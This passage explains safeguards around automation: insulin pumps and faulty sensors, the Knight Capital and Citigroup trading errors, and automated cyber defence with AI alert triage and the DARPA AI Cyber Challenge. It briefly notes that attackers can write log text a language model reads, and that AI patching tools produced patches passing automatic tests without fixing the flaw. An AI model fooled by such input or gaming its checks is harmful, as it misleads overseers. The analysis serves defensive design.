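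The system passed because the researchers had decided beforehand to accept a loss of up to 7 percentage points of time in range, or about an hour and 40 minutes a day. The result is still compatible with a loss of nearly an hour and a half a day, and users may differ on whether never counting carbohydrate again is worth that. The participants had also had 12 weeks to adjust to the system, and the trial excluded people on low-carbohydrate diets. Lal and colleagues describe an earlier study in which 16 adolescents at a camp tried exact carbohydrate entry, a rough meal announcement and no announcement for three days each. Average time in range was between 80% and 83% in all three, but the study was too small to detect a difference.

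The difficulty is that the algorithms Ibrahim and colleagues reviewed typically took 25 to 40 minutes to detect a meal. By then glucose is already rising, and the insulin still has to start working. In one study with a 40-minute delay, time in range was lower than when meals were announced. Across the studies, the median algorithm detected 88% of meals, and 93% of the meals it reported were real. For somebody who eats 21 meals a week, an algorithm with both figures would miss two or three and respond to one or two that never happened. Many of the studies were only simulations.

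The open-source software that CLOSE IT used limits the harm from these mistakes by giving insulin early in small amounts and cutting the background flow to compensate. If the rise in glucose turns out to be brief, the software can prolong the cut. This partly reverses a small mistaken dose, but it would not work for one large bolus.

According to Lal and colleagues, no regulator had cleared a commercial system for use without meal announcements as of January 2026. In November, the pump manufacturer MiniMed (2026) still described its fully closed-loop technology as investigational. Its new pump has a more limited feature that can add insulin when a user misses or underestimates a meal dose.

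Manufacturers, then, have generally expanded automation after evidence supported it, but some users expanded it first. People with diabetes and their families built open-source systems years before companies sold any. Before the trial, some had already adjusted their settings until they could stop announcing meals. They took the risk with their own bodies and could watch the results hour by hour, which is a better justification than a company would have for doing the same to its customers. That close involvement also makes their reports a poor guide to what would happen to somebody less interested in the settings.

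### Limits and fallbacks

Even a system that handles meals acts within limits that a person can inspect, such as a limit on dose size. Tandem's Control-IQ software gives only 60% of the automatic correction it calculates, never more than 6 units, and at most once an hour. This reduces the harm from moderate errors, and the hour's wait gives the sensor time to register the effect of the last dose. A false high reading is still unsafe, because in the earlier example 60% of 3.6 units would lower glucose from 6 to below 1.

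The open-source algorithm also limits the effect of old data. It changes the background insulin rate only through temporary commands that expire after 30 minutes, so if the phone running it dies, the pump returns to its preset rate without having to detect the failure. When readings are more than about 12 minutes old, the algorithm cancels any increase at once but lets a reduction run for up to half an hour, because delivered insulin cannot be removed, while the pump can make up a shortfall later.

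The preset rate is the one a user would have without automation. It doesn't adjust for today's lunch or a long walk, but the user and her doctor chose it for ordinary days and know roughly what it does. It can still be wrong on a given day. *Automated Insulin Delivery for Patients with Type 2 Diabetes* describes a trial of a fully automated system in 26 people with type 2 diabetes who were on dialysis. The only severe episode of low blood sugar during the automated period occurred while the algorithm was not running. Systems also fall back to the preset rate often enough to matter. In Tauschmann and colleagues' trial, automation was active only 71% of the time, though other trials in the same table report more than 90%.

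Users can also switch to manual themselves. Version 7.9 of Tandem's pump software misjudged glucose trends around gaps in the sensor data when glucose was high, so it could give too much or too little insulin, according to the recall text reproduced by ItsRecalled. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lists 85 affected units. According to the FDA record, users should turn the automation off, after which the pump follows its preset profile. Turning it off works well because the user still has a working insulin pump, although it cannot remove insulin already delivered under the skin. A rule for missing data needs as much testing as the dosing formula, because the software went wrong while estimating what had happened in the gap.

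Alarms warn of problems the machine cannot fix, such as a lost signal, a blocked tube or an empty reservoir. They help only if somebody hears them and knows what to do.

### Sensors that read too low

All these safeguards depend on a faulty reading looking abnormal. In November 2025, Abbott (2025) announced that some of its FreeStyle Libre 3 and Libre 3 Plus sensors could give falsely low glucose readings. It traced the fault to one production line, which had made about 3 million sensors for the United States, roughly half of them already used or expired. Abbott had received reports of 736 severe adverse events worldwide, including 57 in the United States, and of seven deaths, all in other countries. The FDA issued an early alert on 2 December. By 7 January, according to the FDA's *Glucose Monitor Sensor Recall*, serious injuries had risen to 860, while deaths remained at seven. These figures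 count reports that Abbott associates with the fault, not cases in which an investigation has established the cause. In February 2026, the FDA put the recall in Class I, its most serious category.

An automated pump that receives a false low reading reduces or stops insulin, as designed. The next reading is low too, so insulin stays reduced or off. Forecasting does not help because the forecast comes from the same readings, just as MCAS relied on a single faulty sensor. A smaller error is harder to notice. The pump steers the *reading* towards the target, so if the sensor always reads 4 mmol/L too low and the target is 6, the pump will hold the user's real glucose near 10 while the screen displays 6.

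The FDA lists eating too much carbohydrate and skipping or delaying insulin as the likely responses to a falsely low glucose reading, and both make things worse. Someone who sees 3.2 mmol/L drinks a glass of juice, as her clinic taught her, and drinks another when the number stays low. If she also wears an automated pump, it reduces her insulin while the juice raises her blood sugar. Because she and the pump rely on the same reading, neither catches the other's error.

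This complicates the argument that pausing is the safe action. Pausing is safe if the pause is short, or if something independent of the sensor ends it. Early suspend-only pumps resumed the background flow of insulin after two hours, whatever the sensor reported, unless the user intervened. That would limit the harm from a false low, but it would also give insulin to somebody who might really be low. It is not clear from the FDA's notice how many of the 860 injured people used automated pumps, and people who dosed themselves by hand could have come to the same harm, so the figure doesn't measure how automation handles bad readings.

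A false high has the opposite effects. In 2024 Abbott recalled some Libre 3 sensors for reading too high, which could lead to extra insulin and then to seizures, coma or death. Epocrates' *FreeStyle Libre 3 sensors recalled due to risk of incorrect high glucose* (2024) lists two injuries and no deaths at the time. Only a small number of sensors had the fault, so the smaller count doesn't show that false highs are less dangerous. The danger of a false reading depends on how large the error is, how long it lasts and whether anyone notices.

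Pumps can also stop unnecessarily when the sensor is working. In 2026 Tandem recalled some of its Mobi pumps because they falsely reported blockages. Newsroom America's *FDA* (2026) says that the pump then suspends insulin until the user acknowledges the alarm and resumes delivery. By 28 October, Tandem had reported 1,248 serious injuries and no deaths. Stopping is a sensible response to a real blockage, because insulin that cannot get through may build up behind it. But the designers made the pause last until the user acted, and the user may be asleep or tired of false alarms. For a different false alarm on the same model, which reported a failed motor, the FDA's *Insulin Pump Correction* told users to switch to their backup method, check their blood sugar regularly and call the company, so the safe default in that case was outside the pump.

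### What remains for the user and the clinician

A finger-prick test can catch a false reading because it measures glucose in a drop of blood and shares no parts with the sensor. Sharma tells patients to do one whenever the sensor reads low, and to ask whether a reading matches how they feel. The FDA advises using a blood meter when readings do not match symptoms or expectations. The test takes about a minute and provides the kind of independent information the Patriot crew lacked when it fired on the Tornado. Patients can more easily spare that minute when the pump has already paused insulin automatically.

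The weak point of finger-prick checks is that people have to remember to do them. The FDA describes these glucose sensors as a replacement for blood testing in most treatment decisions, and many people choose them to stop pricking their fingers. A wrong but plausible reading gives them no reason to start again. Some people also lose the warning symptoms of low glucose after years of diabetes, so how they feel is a less reliable test for them than for others.

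Users keep other judgements because the sensor cannot detect the relevant facts. A runner knows that she is about to set off, but the pump can respond only once her glucose is already falling. She can also tell that she is coming down with flu, or that the tube has come loose under her shirt. Even the fully closed-loop system described in *Lived Experience of Fully Closed-Loop Insulin Delivery in Adults* let the 26 adults in the trial act on such knowledge. They could set the glucose target anywhere between 4.4 and 11.0 mmol/L, and temporarily strengthen or weaken the algorithm with buttons marked "Boost" and "Ease Off".

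Clinicians decide with each patient whether to use automation, and choose the settings that the algorithm takes as given, such as the preset rate and the sensitivity. If the sensitivity is wrong, every correction will be wrong in proportion. Lal and colleagues note that the open-source algorithm has more adjustable settings than any other system and that few specialists know it well enough to get the best from it, though they think many clinicians could learn. The choice of glucose target also depends partly on preference, which no trial can settle. A lower target brings glucose closer to normal but leaves less room before a low, and a night-shift driver who lives alone may reasonably want more room than someone whose partner would hear the alarm.

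People using open-source systems can change how much they delegate from one meal to the next. Someone might let the pump adjust insulin for a sandwich automatically, but count the carbohydrate in a plate of pasta themselves.

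## Trading errors at Knight Capital and Citigroup

Trading software can send hundreds of orders a second, far faster than an insulin pump works, so a mistake can become very expensive before anybody notices it. On 1 August 2012 a faulty program at the American broker Knight Capital traded shares for 45 minutes and cost the firm more than $460 million. On 2 May 2022 a trader at Citigroup in London meant to sell $58 million of shares but entered an order for $444 billion. Citigroup's systems blocked most of the order but sold $1.4 billion of shares before the trader cancelled the rest. Both firms had people watching and messages that pointed to the error, but neither had a limit on the total that would have stopped the orders automatically.

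### Old code on one server

Knight handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. One of its programs, a router called SMARS, split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. The router still contained a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg sent out small orders until a counter showed that they had filled the customer's order. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and did not check whether Power Peg still worked. From then on, Power Peg would not stop by itself if anything started it.

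*In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement order from the US Securities and Exchange Commission, reports that Knight set out to install new code on the router's eight servers in late July 2012. A technician missed one server, and Knight had no rule requiring a colleague to check the work. The new code reused a flag, a marker attached to an order, that had once switched on Power Peg. When the market opened on 1 August, seven servers handled the flagged orders correctly, but on the eighth the flag started Power Peg.

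Knight's customers had placed 212 small orders. The router turned them into 4 million trades in 154 stocks, covering 397 million shares, or about 1.9 million shares for each customer order. Knight ended up with $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and had sold $3.15 billion of shares it did not own.

Staff could have found the fault before the market opened at 9:30. From about 8:01 that morning, one of Knight's systems sent them 97 automated emails that named the router and described the error as "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them.

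Knight's technicians then tried to find the cause while the router kept running. In one attempt, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working. This left only the old code, so flagged orders started Power Peg there too.

### Why nobody stopped the router

The most important missing check was at the action step, where nothing between the router and the exchanges compared outgoing orders with incoming ones. Part of the loop back to sensing was also missing. Another of Knight's systems had recorded that the customers' orders were complete, but the router never received that information.

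When the market opened, senior staff noticed a large position building up in an account that Knight used for trades its systems could not match to a customer's order. But the account held positions from several sources, so they could not quickly tell where this one came from. Their monitoring screen did not display the account's limit or raise an alarm when a position exceeded it, and it lagged when trading was heavy.

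The account had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected it to any system that could stop an order. If the unwanted positions grew at a steady rate, they passed $2 million in less than a second. An automatic block at that level might have interrupted legitimate trading on other days, but even one set 100 times higher would have stopped the router within about a minute and a half.

Knight also had no procedure for halting the router and no guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market, so its technicians tried to diagnose the fault first. A good stop control lets staff disconnect the machine first and look for the cause afterwards. Disconnecting the router would have delayed customers' orders, and nobody knew at the time that the fault was costing an average of $10 million a minute. Somebody therefore needs to decide before an incident how large an unexplained position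 must be to justify a shutdown.

One of Knight's trading groups already had strategies that shut down automatically when losses passed a limit. In October 2011 another desk mistakenly used test data to quote live prices, which cost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system but did not ask whether other systems could also send mistaken orders.

### A basket 7,600 times too large

Two British regulators investigated the Citigroup error. The Financial Conduct Authority's *Final Notice* (2024) and the Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2024) give nearly the same account. The trader wanted to sell a *basket*, a set of shares traded together, that matched a European index. The order screen had one field for the basket's value in dollars and another for the number of units of the index. The trader typed 58 million into the units field, and each unit was worth about $7,700.

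The trader did check the total, but looked at a field that relied on an outside data feed, which was unavailable that morning. The software used −1 in place of the missing price, multiplied it by 58 million units and displayed −58,000,000, which looked like the expected value of the sale. Other fields on the screen showed the true value.

A pop-up then listed 711 warning messages, of which only the first 18 were visible without scrolling. Sixty-five of the 711 concerned *hard blocks*, which cancel an order and which the trader cannot override. The rest concerned *soft blocks*, which are warnings the trader can dismiss. The trader overrode the soft blocks without reading all the messages. A last pop-up gave the value of the remaining orders, about $196 billion, and the trader clicked OK.

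| What happened to the basket | Stock orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Trader entered | 349 | $444bn |
| Hard blocks cancelled | 58 | $248bn |
| Trading system refused | 7 | $7bn |
| Trading system suspended after trading began | 242 | $163bn |
| Remained active until the trader cancelled | 42 | About $25bn |
| Citigroup sold | Parts of 283 | $1.4bn |

Only $1.4 billion went through in 14 minutes, partly because the trading software had split the orders into small pieces to sell over the whole day. The trader discovered the error by accident at 9:07, while checking a colleague's entry on a risk screen, and cancelled the basket at 9:10 after several attempts.

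Citigroup's monitoring teams did not help. The team that normally watched these orders was on leave, and the team covering for it received 284 alerts about unusually large orders but did not pass them on. At the time, its members were phoning other desks and reading the news to find out why European markets were falling. A third team's software filtered out 226 of 234 suspension alerts. That team sent an email 20 minutes after the trader cancelled the basket, got no answer, and followed up four hours later.

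The FCA fined Citigroup £27.8 million and the Prudential Regulation Authority fined it £33.9 million, both after a 30% discount for settling. Nasdaq Stockholm (2024) fined Citigroup's European arm a further 6 million kronor. Knight had paid $12 million to settle its case, according to the SEC (2013). Even without the fines, the trading losses, which were $48 million in Citigroup's case, would have been a good reason for both firms to install better controls.

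### Hard blocks and warnings

Someone chooses the limit for a hard block in advance, when no order is waiting, whereas a warning leaves the decision to the person who has just made the mistake and still believes the order is right.

Citigroup's traders also had reason to expect that a warning meant little. In November 2020 a trader on the same desk closed a pop-up that pointed to a real fault, and explained that problems with market data often triggered it. The bank's internal auditors had reported in August 2020 that nobody monitored how traders overrode soft blocks, so Citigroup could not tell whether its warnings worked. People who must approve one request after another from an AI agent can also fall into the habit of dismissing prompts without checking them.

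Better pop-up design would help, up to a point. One soft block applied to baskets above $100 million, and its message might have stopped the trader if it had clearly stated the total. But the message was at the bottom of the list and, because of the missing data, showed only that the software could not find the total. The FCA argues that well-designed pop-ups make traders pause and reflect. But the last pop-up was short and gave the correct total for the remaining orders, which was more than 3,000 times what the trader intended to sell. The trader still accepted it, much as some students in Manzey and colleagues' experiments followed a wrong diagnosis despite having the correct information on the screen.

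A hard block on the whole basket would have prevented the sale. Citigroup's New York desk had used a $4 billion block since 2013, but the bank did not add one in London until 11 days after the error. A $4 billion limit catches only very large mistakes, since it is about 70 times what the trader meant to sell. A lower limit would catch more errors but would also stop more genuine trades. Warnings are most useful for orders below the limit that are unusual but may be correct. Requiring a second trader to confirm those orders would at least involve someone who had not made the mistake.

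Even hard limits need regular review. Citigroup's trading system suspended orders in a stock if its price had moved too far since the order arrived. In March 2020 staff raised that threshold from 5% to 15% because the pandemic had made prices volatile, and nobody reviewed it afterwards. In 2022 the control suspended only eight orders. A limit that traders can change themselves gives little more protection than a warning they can dismiss. In another part of the bank, traders changed the maximum size in an automated quoting system about 985 times in 14 months without approval, unaware that Citigroup's rules required it.

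A control can also fail without anyone inside the firm noticing. In January 2021 Citigroup switched off a duplicate check in its order router, and a software bug also disabled three other controls, including one that blocked repeated orders. In May the router began sending about 600 orders a second for one stock. Citigroup's monitors received no alert, because the control that would have triggered it was disabled. An exchange noticed the unusual orders, and Citigroup's staff stopped them within the next 18 minutes. By then the router had generated more than a million orders.

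### Controls outside the firm

The SEC's market access rule, adopted in 2010, requires brokers to have their own controls to block orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits, look like duplicates, or have an implausible price or size. Each broker's chief executive must certify compliance every year. Knight's chief executive signed a certificate in March 2012, but the review behind it had mostly listed the firm's existing controls and confirmed that they worked, without considering what would happen if the router malfunctioned.

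Exchanges have controls that do not depend on the broker's software. The table compares them with the broker's own limits.

| Control | When it acts | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-trade limit | Before an order leaves the broker | Stops the order |
| Price band | When a trade would be too far from recent prices | Limits the price, and may lead to a pause |
| Market-wide halt | When the whole market has fallen sharply | Stops everyone's trading for a time |
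| Cancellation | After trades at clearly wrong prices | Reverses the trades |

Since 2013, US exchanges have used price bands for individual shares. For most large companies during most of the day, the band extends 5% above and below the average price over the previous five minutes. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in that share pauses for five minutes.

When Knight's router failed, US exchanges had a simpler system that paused trading in a stock after a sharp price move. In a statement quoted in CMS's *SEC* (2012), Mary Schapiro, then the SEC's chair, said these pauses had helped to limit the damage. But price controls cannot detect an order for far too many shares at a normal price. A pause also stops everyone from trading the stock but leaves the faulty machine running, so the machine can keep trading other stocks and return to the paused one when the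 pause ends.

Market-wide halts in the United States depend on how far the S&P 500, an index of large companies, has fallen since the previous day's close. A fall of 7% or 13% before 3:25 p.m. stops trading for 15 minutes. A fall of 20% closes the market for the day. These halts could not have helped much against Knight's error, because the router was buying some stocks and selling others in similar amounts.

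Citigroup's sale moved whole markets. Nasdaq Stockholm's disciplinary committee found that the Swedish index fell by about 8%, the Finnish by 7% and the Danish by 6.5%, and that prices were roughly back to their earlier levels after about seven minutes. The exchange had also complained that Citigroup had not kept its contact details up to date, which matters when an exchange needs to reach a firm within minutes.

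### Whether halts calm markets

The case for a halt is that it gives people time to find out whether prices are falling because of bad news or a mistake. On 2 May 2022 there was no news to justify the fall, and investors who sold at the bottom would have got a better price by waiting ten minutes.

The argument against trading halts is that they can speed up the falls that trigger them. Suppose an investor has to raise cash today and the index is down 6%. If she expects trading to stop at 7%, she has a reason to sell now in case she cannot sell later. If many others do the same, their sales push the loss to 7%. Economists call this the magnet effect. It should be stronger when the halt is long, because a 15-minute wait does her little harm, while a closure for the day could leave her without the money.

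China's experience in January 2016 fits that argument. Under its new rules, a 5% fall stopped trading for 15 minutes and a 7% fall closed the market for the day. On both 4 and 7 January, the market reached the first threshold and then hit the second within minutes of reopening. Regulators suspended the system after four days. The two thresholds were so close together that anyone still holding shares after the first halt had good reason to sell quickly. But investors were also worried about China's economy and currency, so prices might have fallen as far without any halts.

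The American system has a wider gap between its thresholds. In March 2020, as the pandemic spread, the S&P 500 fell by 7% on four days and triggered the first market-wide halts since 1997. It never reached 13% on those days, but it closed down 7.6%, 9.5%, 12% and 5.2%, so on three of them it ended lower than when the halt began. A review by US exchanges and brokers concluded in 2021 that the halts seemed to have calmed trading. That is plausible, but there is no way to know how those days would have gone without halts, and the exchanges were judging their own rules.

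Because the thresholds reset each day, they can also miss a slower crash. In April 2025, after the United States announced new tariffs, the S&P 500 fell by more than 10% in two days without triggering a halt, because neither day's fall reached 7%.

European exchanges design trading halts differently. Nasdaq's Nordic exchanges set separate thresholds for each stock, according to Bloomberg's *Citi’s Painful Flash Crash Highlights Risks From Algo Trades* (2022). After Citigroup's error, the head of the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) said it might be worth discussing how exchanges design halts, Euronews (2022) reported. ESMA issued guidance to national regulators in October 2023. Regulation Tomorrow's *ESMA publishes supervisory briefing on the calibration of circuit breakers* (2023) notes that settings differed significantly even between exchanges trading the same products.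 If one exchange halts a stock, sellers can move to another that is still trading it.

### Cancelling trades

An exchange can reverse a trading error by cancelling the trades. In the flash crash of 6 May 2010, US share prices collapsed and recovered within minutes. Exchanges cancelled trades at prices at least 60% away from those before the fall. They chose that threshold after the crash, and the SEC found the process neither clear nor transparent. An investor who had sold at 59% below the earlier price got nothing back. The SEC and the exchanges then agreed rules that set the limits in advance.

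Under those rules, the New York Stock Exchange cancelled trades in only six stocks, where prices had moved at least 30% from the opening price. One was Wizzard Software, which had closed at $3.50 the night before and rose above $14. Trades in Harley-Davidson, which fell 12%, stood. Knight wanted to cancel more, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in *Please Tell the Regulators* (2012) by the campaign group Better Markets, but the SEC held to the rules. Schapiro later said she had no concrete plans to change them, Financial Planning's *Schapiro* reported.

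Cancelling every mistaken trade would have been unfair to the people on the other side. A pension fund that sold shares to Knight and used the money to buy others would have got its old shares back and still had to pay for the new ones. Cancellation would also have shifted losses from Knight, which could have prevented the mistake, to people who had no way to prevent it.

Citigroup's trades also stood. Nasdaq said it saw no reason to cancel them, because a customer's sale had caused the fall and the exchange's own systems had worked (Mellor, 2022, *One Citi trader’s bungled inputting error sparked a flash crash*).

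If a trade is not cancelled, a firm can reverse it only by making the opposite trade at the current market price. Knight's router had pushed up the prices of many stocks it bought, and the firm then had to sell them for less, according to The New York Times' *Knight Capital Says Trading Glitch Cost It $440 Million* (2012). Knight's final loss was about 7% of the positions it had mistakenly built up.

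## Automatic containment of cyberattacks

The errors at Knight Capital and Citigroup were accidents, but software that defends a computer network works against people who want it to fail and who can write some of the data it relies on. It also has to act quickly, because an intruder who controls one computer will usually try to reach others from it. *Containment* means stopping that spread, for example by disconnecting the computer from the network. It often happens before anyone understands the whole attack.

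### One alert, from log to containment

Suppose a laptop in a company's accounts department connects at 2:14 a.m. to a foreign address that no other machine in the company has contacted. The laptop, the firewall and the login server each record events in a log. Sensing means collecting these logs in one place, usually a *security information and event management* (SIEM) system, where staff and software can search them.

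Sense-making starts with correlation. A rule in the SIEM connects the strange address with a login ten minutes earlier, from a city the laptop's owner has never visited, and raises an alert. Somebody then has to *triage* the alert, or decide whether it deserves an investigation. *CORTEX* (2025) describes security teams that often receive tens of thousands of alerts a day, and cites studies in which nearly 99% were false. Recent industry reports put the figure at 40–45%. The rate must vary widely between networks, and probably also with what each survey counted as false.

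The decision usually comes from a *playbook*, a written procedure for a particular kind of incident. Integrated Adaptive Cyber Defense (IACD), the American framework built on the four steps, translates playbooks into workflows that software can run. In the IACD (2016) reference architecture, the software can look for a response from an outside source if the organisation has no suitable one on file.

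For the laptop, the action might be any of those below. The approvals in the last column are typical, but organisations differ.

| Action | Harm if there was no attack | How to undo it | Who usually approves it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block an outside address | Staff lose a website or a supplier's service | Delete the rule, which takes seconds | Often nobody, if no machine uses the address |
| Quarantine a file | A program stops working | Restore the file | Often nobody |
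| Disable an account | One person cannot work, or every program that uses the account fails | Re-enable it and restart whatever failed | An analyst; the system's owner if programs use the account |
| Isolate a machine | One person cannot work, or everyone who depends on a server is cut off | Reconnect it remotely, or by hand if that fails | An analyst for a laptop; the system's owner for a server |
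| Erase and rebuild a machine | Recent work and evidence disappear | Restore from backups, if they exist | A manager |

The same command can cause minor or serious disruption depending on its target. Disabling an accountant's login interrupts her work for a morning, but disabling the account that the payroll software uses to reach its database could delay everyone's wages. A playbook that treats all accounts alike will eventually disable both kinds.

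### What the IACD pilots measured

The best-documented trial of this kind of automation took place in 2018 at three financial institutions and FS-ISAC, an organisation through which financial firms share warnings about attacks. *IACD & FS ISAC Financial Pilot Results* (Frick, 2018) describes how they handled *indicators of compromise*, details such as an internet address or a file's fingerprint that someone has linked to an attack.

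When an indicator arrived, software compared it with lists of known good and known bad addresses, looked up its reputation, and searched 30 days of logs for any machine that had contacted it. The software wrote a summary for an analyst, who chose a response, and then the software blocked the address and closed the case.

| Average time per indicator | With automation | By hand |
|---|---|---|
| Produce the indicator | 1 min | 5 h 49 min |
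| Start a response | 3 min | 4 h |
| Block it and close the case | 3 h 3 min | 10 min |
| Total | 3 h 7 min | 9 h 59 min |

Automation made the last step much slower, because cases waited about three hours for an analyst's approval. Without the wait, the total would have been about seven minutes. The times are approximate, since Frick calls the 5 hours 49 minutes a median in one place and an average in another. More importantly, he doesn't report how many blocks analysts rejected or how much legitimate traffic the software blocked, so the results measure the delay from human approval but not its benefit.

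Some workflows blocked an address without human approval when the log search found that no machine had contacted it. Frick calls such actions *low regret*. Blocking an address that nobody uses does little harm even if the address is harmless, so it requires less certainty about the attack. But the log search can miss addresses that are rarely used. An accounts department may visit a tax office's website once a year, and a search of the past 30 days would usually miss that visit.

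A later pilot relied on the same idea. Johns Hopkins APL's *New Cyber Defense Feed Protects Government Systems in Live Trial* describes a year in which Arizona, Louisiana, Massachusetts and Texas shared indicators automatically. The time from warning to defence fell from about three days to under three minutes, and one state blocked 270,000 attacks from a single source on the day it first appeared. The laboratory led the trial, and its announcement gives no figure for mistaken blocks. The number of attacks from one source is also weak evidence of how many would have done damage.

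Frick suggests finding low-regret actions by asking what an organisation already allows its vendors to do, and why. This is a sensible starting point, but the largest outage described below began with a permission given to a vendor.

### AI systems that triage alerts

If approval takes up most of the time, an obvious remedy is to have AI do the analyst's first job, sorting real alerts from false ones. *SIR-Bench* (2026) tested an investigation agent on 475 real attacks and 319 harmless cases. On average over ten runs in two weeks, the agent recognised 97% of the attacks and dismissed 73% of the harmless cases. The comparison figures for human analysts are 85–90% and 70–80%, but they come from general operational data rather than from analysts working through the same cases.

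Whether 73% is good enough depends on what share of alerts are real. The table applies the agent's error rates to 10,000 alerts, first with 1% of them real and then with 55%, which are roughly the two extremes that *CORTEX* cites.

| | 1% real | 55% real |
|---|---|---|
| Real attacks | 100 | 5,500 |
| Attacks the agent passes on | 97 | 5,338 |
| False alerts the agent passes on | 2,638 | 1,199 |
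| Share of passed-on alerts that are real | 4% | 82% |

In the first network, the agent would still be useful as a filter. It would remove almost three-quarters of the analysts' alerts but miss three attacks. If it could isolate machines by itself, however, it would cut off about 27 machines that were not under attack for every one that was. Better detection of attacks would barely change that ratio, because nearly all the mistakes come from the 9,900 harmless alerts.

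The agent's results also varied by type of attack. For password guessing, it recognised over 99% of attacks but dismissed only 61% of harmless cases. A playbook that disabled an account whenever the agent reported password guessing would also disable accounts in the other 39% of harmless cases, such as when someone struggles to remember a new password after a holiday.

A high accuracy figure can hide missed attacks when most alerts are false. *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026) reports that GPT-5 triaged one set of 35 alerts with 97% accuracy and Claude 4.5 Sonnet with 89%. Only five of those alerts were real attacks, and each model missed one. An analyst who dismissed every alert would have scored 86%. Detecting four of five attacks is compatible with a true detection rate anywhere between about 28% and 99%. On a larger set from another source, split evenly between real and false alerts,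 the models scored 98% and 96%.

The work also gets harder when nobody has gathered the evidence beforehand. SIABench, an earlier benchmark, supplies each alert with a selected file of network traffic. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026) instead gives five types of AI agent one alert at a time and access to a live SIEM, where they have to find the evidence themselves. This is much closer to an analyst's job. The October paper describes using AI agents for this first stage of triage as still largely unexplored.

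*Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) has the strongest design so far among studies of AI working alongside people. It compared analysts who had help from a Microsoft agent with a control group as they judged emails that staff had reported as suspicious. Analysts with the agent found up to 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute, and their verdicts were 77% more accurate. Bono works for Microsoft, and part of the gain in speed came from the agent putting the emails most likely to be malicious at the top of the queue, which helps analysts find more of them per minute even if their judgement is no better.

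Bono also found that analysts did not automatically accept the agent's verdict that an email was malicious. This is encouraging after the experiments in which students followed wrong diagnoses, and it would help to prevent false actions. Misses depend on how analysts handle the emails that the agent labels harmless. Analysts with the agent spent 53% more time on malicious emails. This is efficient as long as the agent has sorted the emails correctly, but an attack that it places at the bottom of the queue may get only a glance.

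### Inputs that an attacker can write

The kind of calculation that showed two angle-of-attack sensors to be much safer than one on the 737 MAX applies to sensors that fail by accident. It is less reliable for cyberattacks because an attacker can choose when and how to deceive a network's defences. If software acts only when two logs agree, an attacker who can influence both can make them agree.

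Some attackers try to avoid detection. They may imitate ordinary work or introduce unusual activity gradually, so that software trained on past behaviour comes to treat it as normal. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) cites a decade of research showing that people who understand how a defensive model was built can evade, corrupt or misdirect it. Language models add a further weakness because logs record what an attacker typed, so a model that reads them is reading text the attacker wrote (*Poisoning the Watchtower*, 2026).

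Other attackers try to trigger automatic responses against legitimate users and systems. Many systems lock an account after several wrong passwords, which lets anyone who knows the staff's usernames lock them out. Attackers can exploit every automatic response in the table of containment actions in the same way. If suspicious traffic is enough to isolate a server, anyone who can produce that traffic can take the server offline without breaking into it. IACD warned in 2016 that attackers would try to make its own automation block or quarantine legitimate activity, much as Herring and Willett had warned about forged traffic from customers.

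An attacker can therefore raise the rate of false actions at will, and the rate measured on ordinary alerts doesn't show how high it could go. Better detection helps only partly, and it is usually easier to limit what a deceived machine can do. An organisation can keep a list of addresses and accounts that the software may never block, and make every block expire after an hour unless someone renews it. It can also require evidence that the attacker can't fake by writing to the logs, such as a phone call to the laptop's owner. Ordinary software should enforce these limits, outside any language model that reads the logs.

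A cap on the number of actions is riskier. If the software may isolate only five machines an hour without approval, an attacker who tries to trick it into isolating 400 can take only five offline before a person looks. But the same cap would let a real infection spread through the other 395. One compromise is a low cap for servers and a high one for laptops, since losing a laptop for an hour harms fewer people than losing a server.

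### The AI Cyber Challenge

Machines have gone further without human help in a slower kind of defence, finding and repairing software flaws before attackers can use them. In August 2025, DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, held the final of its AI Cyber Challenge. Seven teams built systems to search real open-source programs for planted flaws. The systems proved each flaw by producing an input that triggered it, then wrote a patch to repair it. The final lasted about 143 hours, and the rules prohibited human interaction throughout, according to the runner-up, Trail of Bits (2025).

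DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that the competing systems together found 54 of the 63 planted flaws and patched 43, which is 68% of those planted and 80% of those found. (One sentence of the announcement gives the 68% as a share of the flaws found, which does not match its own numbers.) In the semifinal a year earlier, the systems found 37% and patched 25%. The average task cost about $152.

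#### Patches that pass every test

A system could test a patch automatically by checking that the program still ran, that the input no longer crashed it, and that the program's own tests still passed. These checks miss many bad patches. In *SoK*, Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) gave the same flaws to two simpler AI patching tools under laboratory conditions and had two experts review every patch that passed the automatic checks. The experts rejected 20 of 53 patches from one tool and 26 of 57 from the other.

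Some of these patches treated the symptom without fixing the cause. For example, where a program could get stuck in an endless loop, a tool limited the number of repetitions. Another patch stopped an image library from crashing but made it produce the wrong colours at the edges of pictures. The two highest-scoring teams did better, but 16% and 21% of their patches were wrong.

Three of the seven systems had a language model judge patches, which raises the question of whether one model can reliably catch another's mistakes. Ghanem uses an older result from software engineering to show why it may not. For each piece of work, let b be the chance that the first model makes an error and t the chance that the second misses it. If the two chances are independent for any given piece of work, the share of work that ends up with an undetected error is

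average(b) × average(t) + covariance(b, t)

The covariance is positive when both models tend to fail on the same problems. Suppose half the flaws are easy, with b and t both at 2%, and half are hard, with both at 38%. Each model then fails 20% of the time on average, and multiplying these averages suggests that errors will get through on 4% of flaws. The true figure is 7.2%, because nearly all the failures fall on the hard flaws. Ghanem hypothesizes that models trained on similar data will share more blind spots, though he says nobody has yet measured this across writing, defending and testing software. A check that works differently, such as running the patched program on random inputs, is less likely to miss the same errors.

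#### Why the organisers could keep people out

The ban on human help also meant that nobody could restart a system that broke down. Zhang and colleagues conclude that stability explains most of the difference in scores. Two strong systems stopped scoring part-way through, probably because one large program needed about a terabyte of disk space. Another system's central scheduler ran out of memory, and its only output was more than 1,200 proofs of the same flaw. If a hospital had been relying on one of these systems, it would have had no working defence until somebody noticed the failure.

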